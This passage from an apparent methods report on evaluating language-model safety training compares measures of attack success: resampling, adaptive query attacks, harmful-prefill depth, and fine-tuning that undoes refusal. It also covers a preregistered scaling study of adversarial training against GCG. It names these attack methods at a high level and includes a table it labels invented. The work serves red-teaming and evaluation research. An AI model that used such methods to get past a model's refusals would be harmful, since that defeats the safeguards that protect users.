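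| ASR@N | Rare harmful answers that appear on resampling | Near 0% if N is too small, near 100% if it is too large | 100 requests × 1,000 samples = 100,000 answers | Whole curve and median attempts to success |
| Adaptive ASR | Weaknesses that a search can find | Near 100% if the attack is too strong | 100 requests × 200 queries × 3 runs = up to 60,000 answers, plus the attacker's own computation | ASR at several budgets and median queries to success |
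| Prefill depth curve | Whether refusal survives a harmful beginning | Near 0% refusal at long prefills, or near 100% at short ones after recovery training | 300 requests × 8 lengths × 5 samples = 12,000 answers | Average refusal rate over a fixed range of lengths |
| Steps to threshold | Whether refusal survives fine-tuning | When every model fails within a few steps | 2 fine-tuning runs × 10 checks × 300 requests = 6,000 answers, plus the training | Median steps, from a survival curve if some runs never cross |

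The main arm has 30 models, five at each of six doses, and the arm with repeated examples adds ten. Resampling is the most expensive measure, with 3 million answers for the main arm, although Biroli generated four times as many for a single model. If money is short, the experimenter can use fewer samples per request and extend the curve cautiously.

The numbers in the next table are invented to show how doses that look alike on a direct test could differ on the other measures.

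| Safety examples | Harmful answers to 300 plain requests | ASR@1,000 | Adaptive ASR, 50 queries | Refusal after 10 harmful tokens | Steps to threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 210 | over 99% | 100% | 3% | 0 |
| 250 | 2 | 74% | 95% | 12% | 14 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 62% | 84% | 20% | 19 |
| 4,000 | 0 | 42% | 66% | 27% | 27 |
| 16,000 | 0 | 21% | 47% | 31% | 38 |
| 64,000 | 0 | 9% | 31% | 33% | 52 |

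The direct test separates the zero dose from the rest but can't reliably separate the non-zero doses from one another, since a difference of two harmful answers in 300 could easily be chance. Yet the average probability of a harmful answer falls from 0.7 percent at the smallest non-zero dose to 0.01 percent at the largest. The ASR@1,000 column follows from these averages if the probability varies between requests according to a Beta distribution with α = 0.5.

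The other measures don't all change in the same way. Refusal after ten harmful tokens has almost stopped improving by 16,000 examples, while steps to threshold still rises by more than a third with the last increase in dose. In a real study, this pattern would suggest that more ordinary refusals make the training harder to undo but do little to help the model recover from a harmful beginning. Averaging the columns into one depth score would hide this difference.

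Testing five outcomes also makes a false positive more likely. If the dose had no effect and the tests were independent, at least one would be significant at the 5 percent level about 23 percent of the time. To reduce this risk, the experimenter can name one primary outcome beforehand or test each of the five at the 1 percent level.

### Choosing a target before seeing the results

Canale's study is a useful example of fixing such choices in advance. It sets a target failure rate and measures how much training each model needs to reach it, rather than comparing how safe the models are after the same training. It then analyzes how the amount of training needed changes with model size. Canale publicly registered the target, the statistical analysis and the rule for interpreting the results before looking at any outcomes, and reports the departures from that plan.

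The main analysis uses other researchers' published data on Pythia models of eight sizes, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters. These models classify text, for example as spam, so a failure is a wrong label, not a harmful answer. Those researchers trained the models to resist GCG, the gradient-based search for misleading strings. Canale's target was an ASR of at most 10 percent that held at the next check, with accuracy on ordinary text within two points of its starting value.

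The computation needed to reach the target grew as N^0.60, where N is model size, with a 95 percent interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. A model ten times larger therefore needed about four times as much computation. Pretraining computation grew tenfold over the same range, so the defence used a smaller share of it in larger models. The result may understate the growth, because the smaller models trained for more rounds against attacks that strengthened more slowly, which probably increased the computation they needed.

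The exponent is also specific to the training method. When the researchers trained the classifiers against a weaker attack, none got below an ASR of 15 percent under GCG, so every measurement was censored and Canale could not estimate an exponent.

A poorly placed target can make this kind of result misleading. In a second experiment, Canale trained Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters to choose false answers no more than 10 percent of the time. Before this training, the smallest model chose false answers 53 percent of the time and the largest only 12 percent, so the largest had to improve by just two points. The exponent for the computation needed was 0.09, which suggests that the computation hardly grows with model size. When Canale instead used half of each model's starting rate as the target, the exponent rose to 0.57.

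The same problem is worse when the target is at the ceiling of an easy test. Suppose the target in the invented study is a harmful-answer rate of at most 1 percent on plain requests. The smallest non-zero dose, 250 examples, already meets it, so a researcher would conclude that the other 63,750 add nothing. If the target is instead an adaptive ASR of at most 50 percent within 50 queries, the required dose is between 4,000 and 16,000 examples.

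The same thing happens with real data. All four doses that Perin and colleagues gave their Llama copies would meet the 1 percent target, so the required dose could be anything up to 22,500 examples. If the target were instead at most 20 percent after the mathematics training, only the largest dose, 65,600 examples, would meet it.

In a study of model size, an easy target could also make larger models look no harder to safety-train. If models of every size met the target at the smallest dose tested, the number of examples needed would appear constant, even if resistance to adaptive attacks took far more examples in larger models. Making the target stricter on the same test doesn't help much, because 300 answers without a failure aren't enough to show whether a model has reached a failure rate of 0.1 percent.

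A pilot study can find a better target. The zero-dose model should clearly miss it, the model given the largest dose should clearly meet it, and some models given intermediate doses should fall on each side. The experimenter should then register the target, attack, budget, judge, and limits on needless refusals and lost capability, and train new models for the main study.
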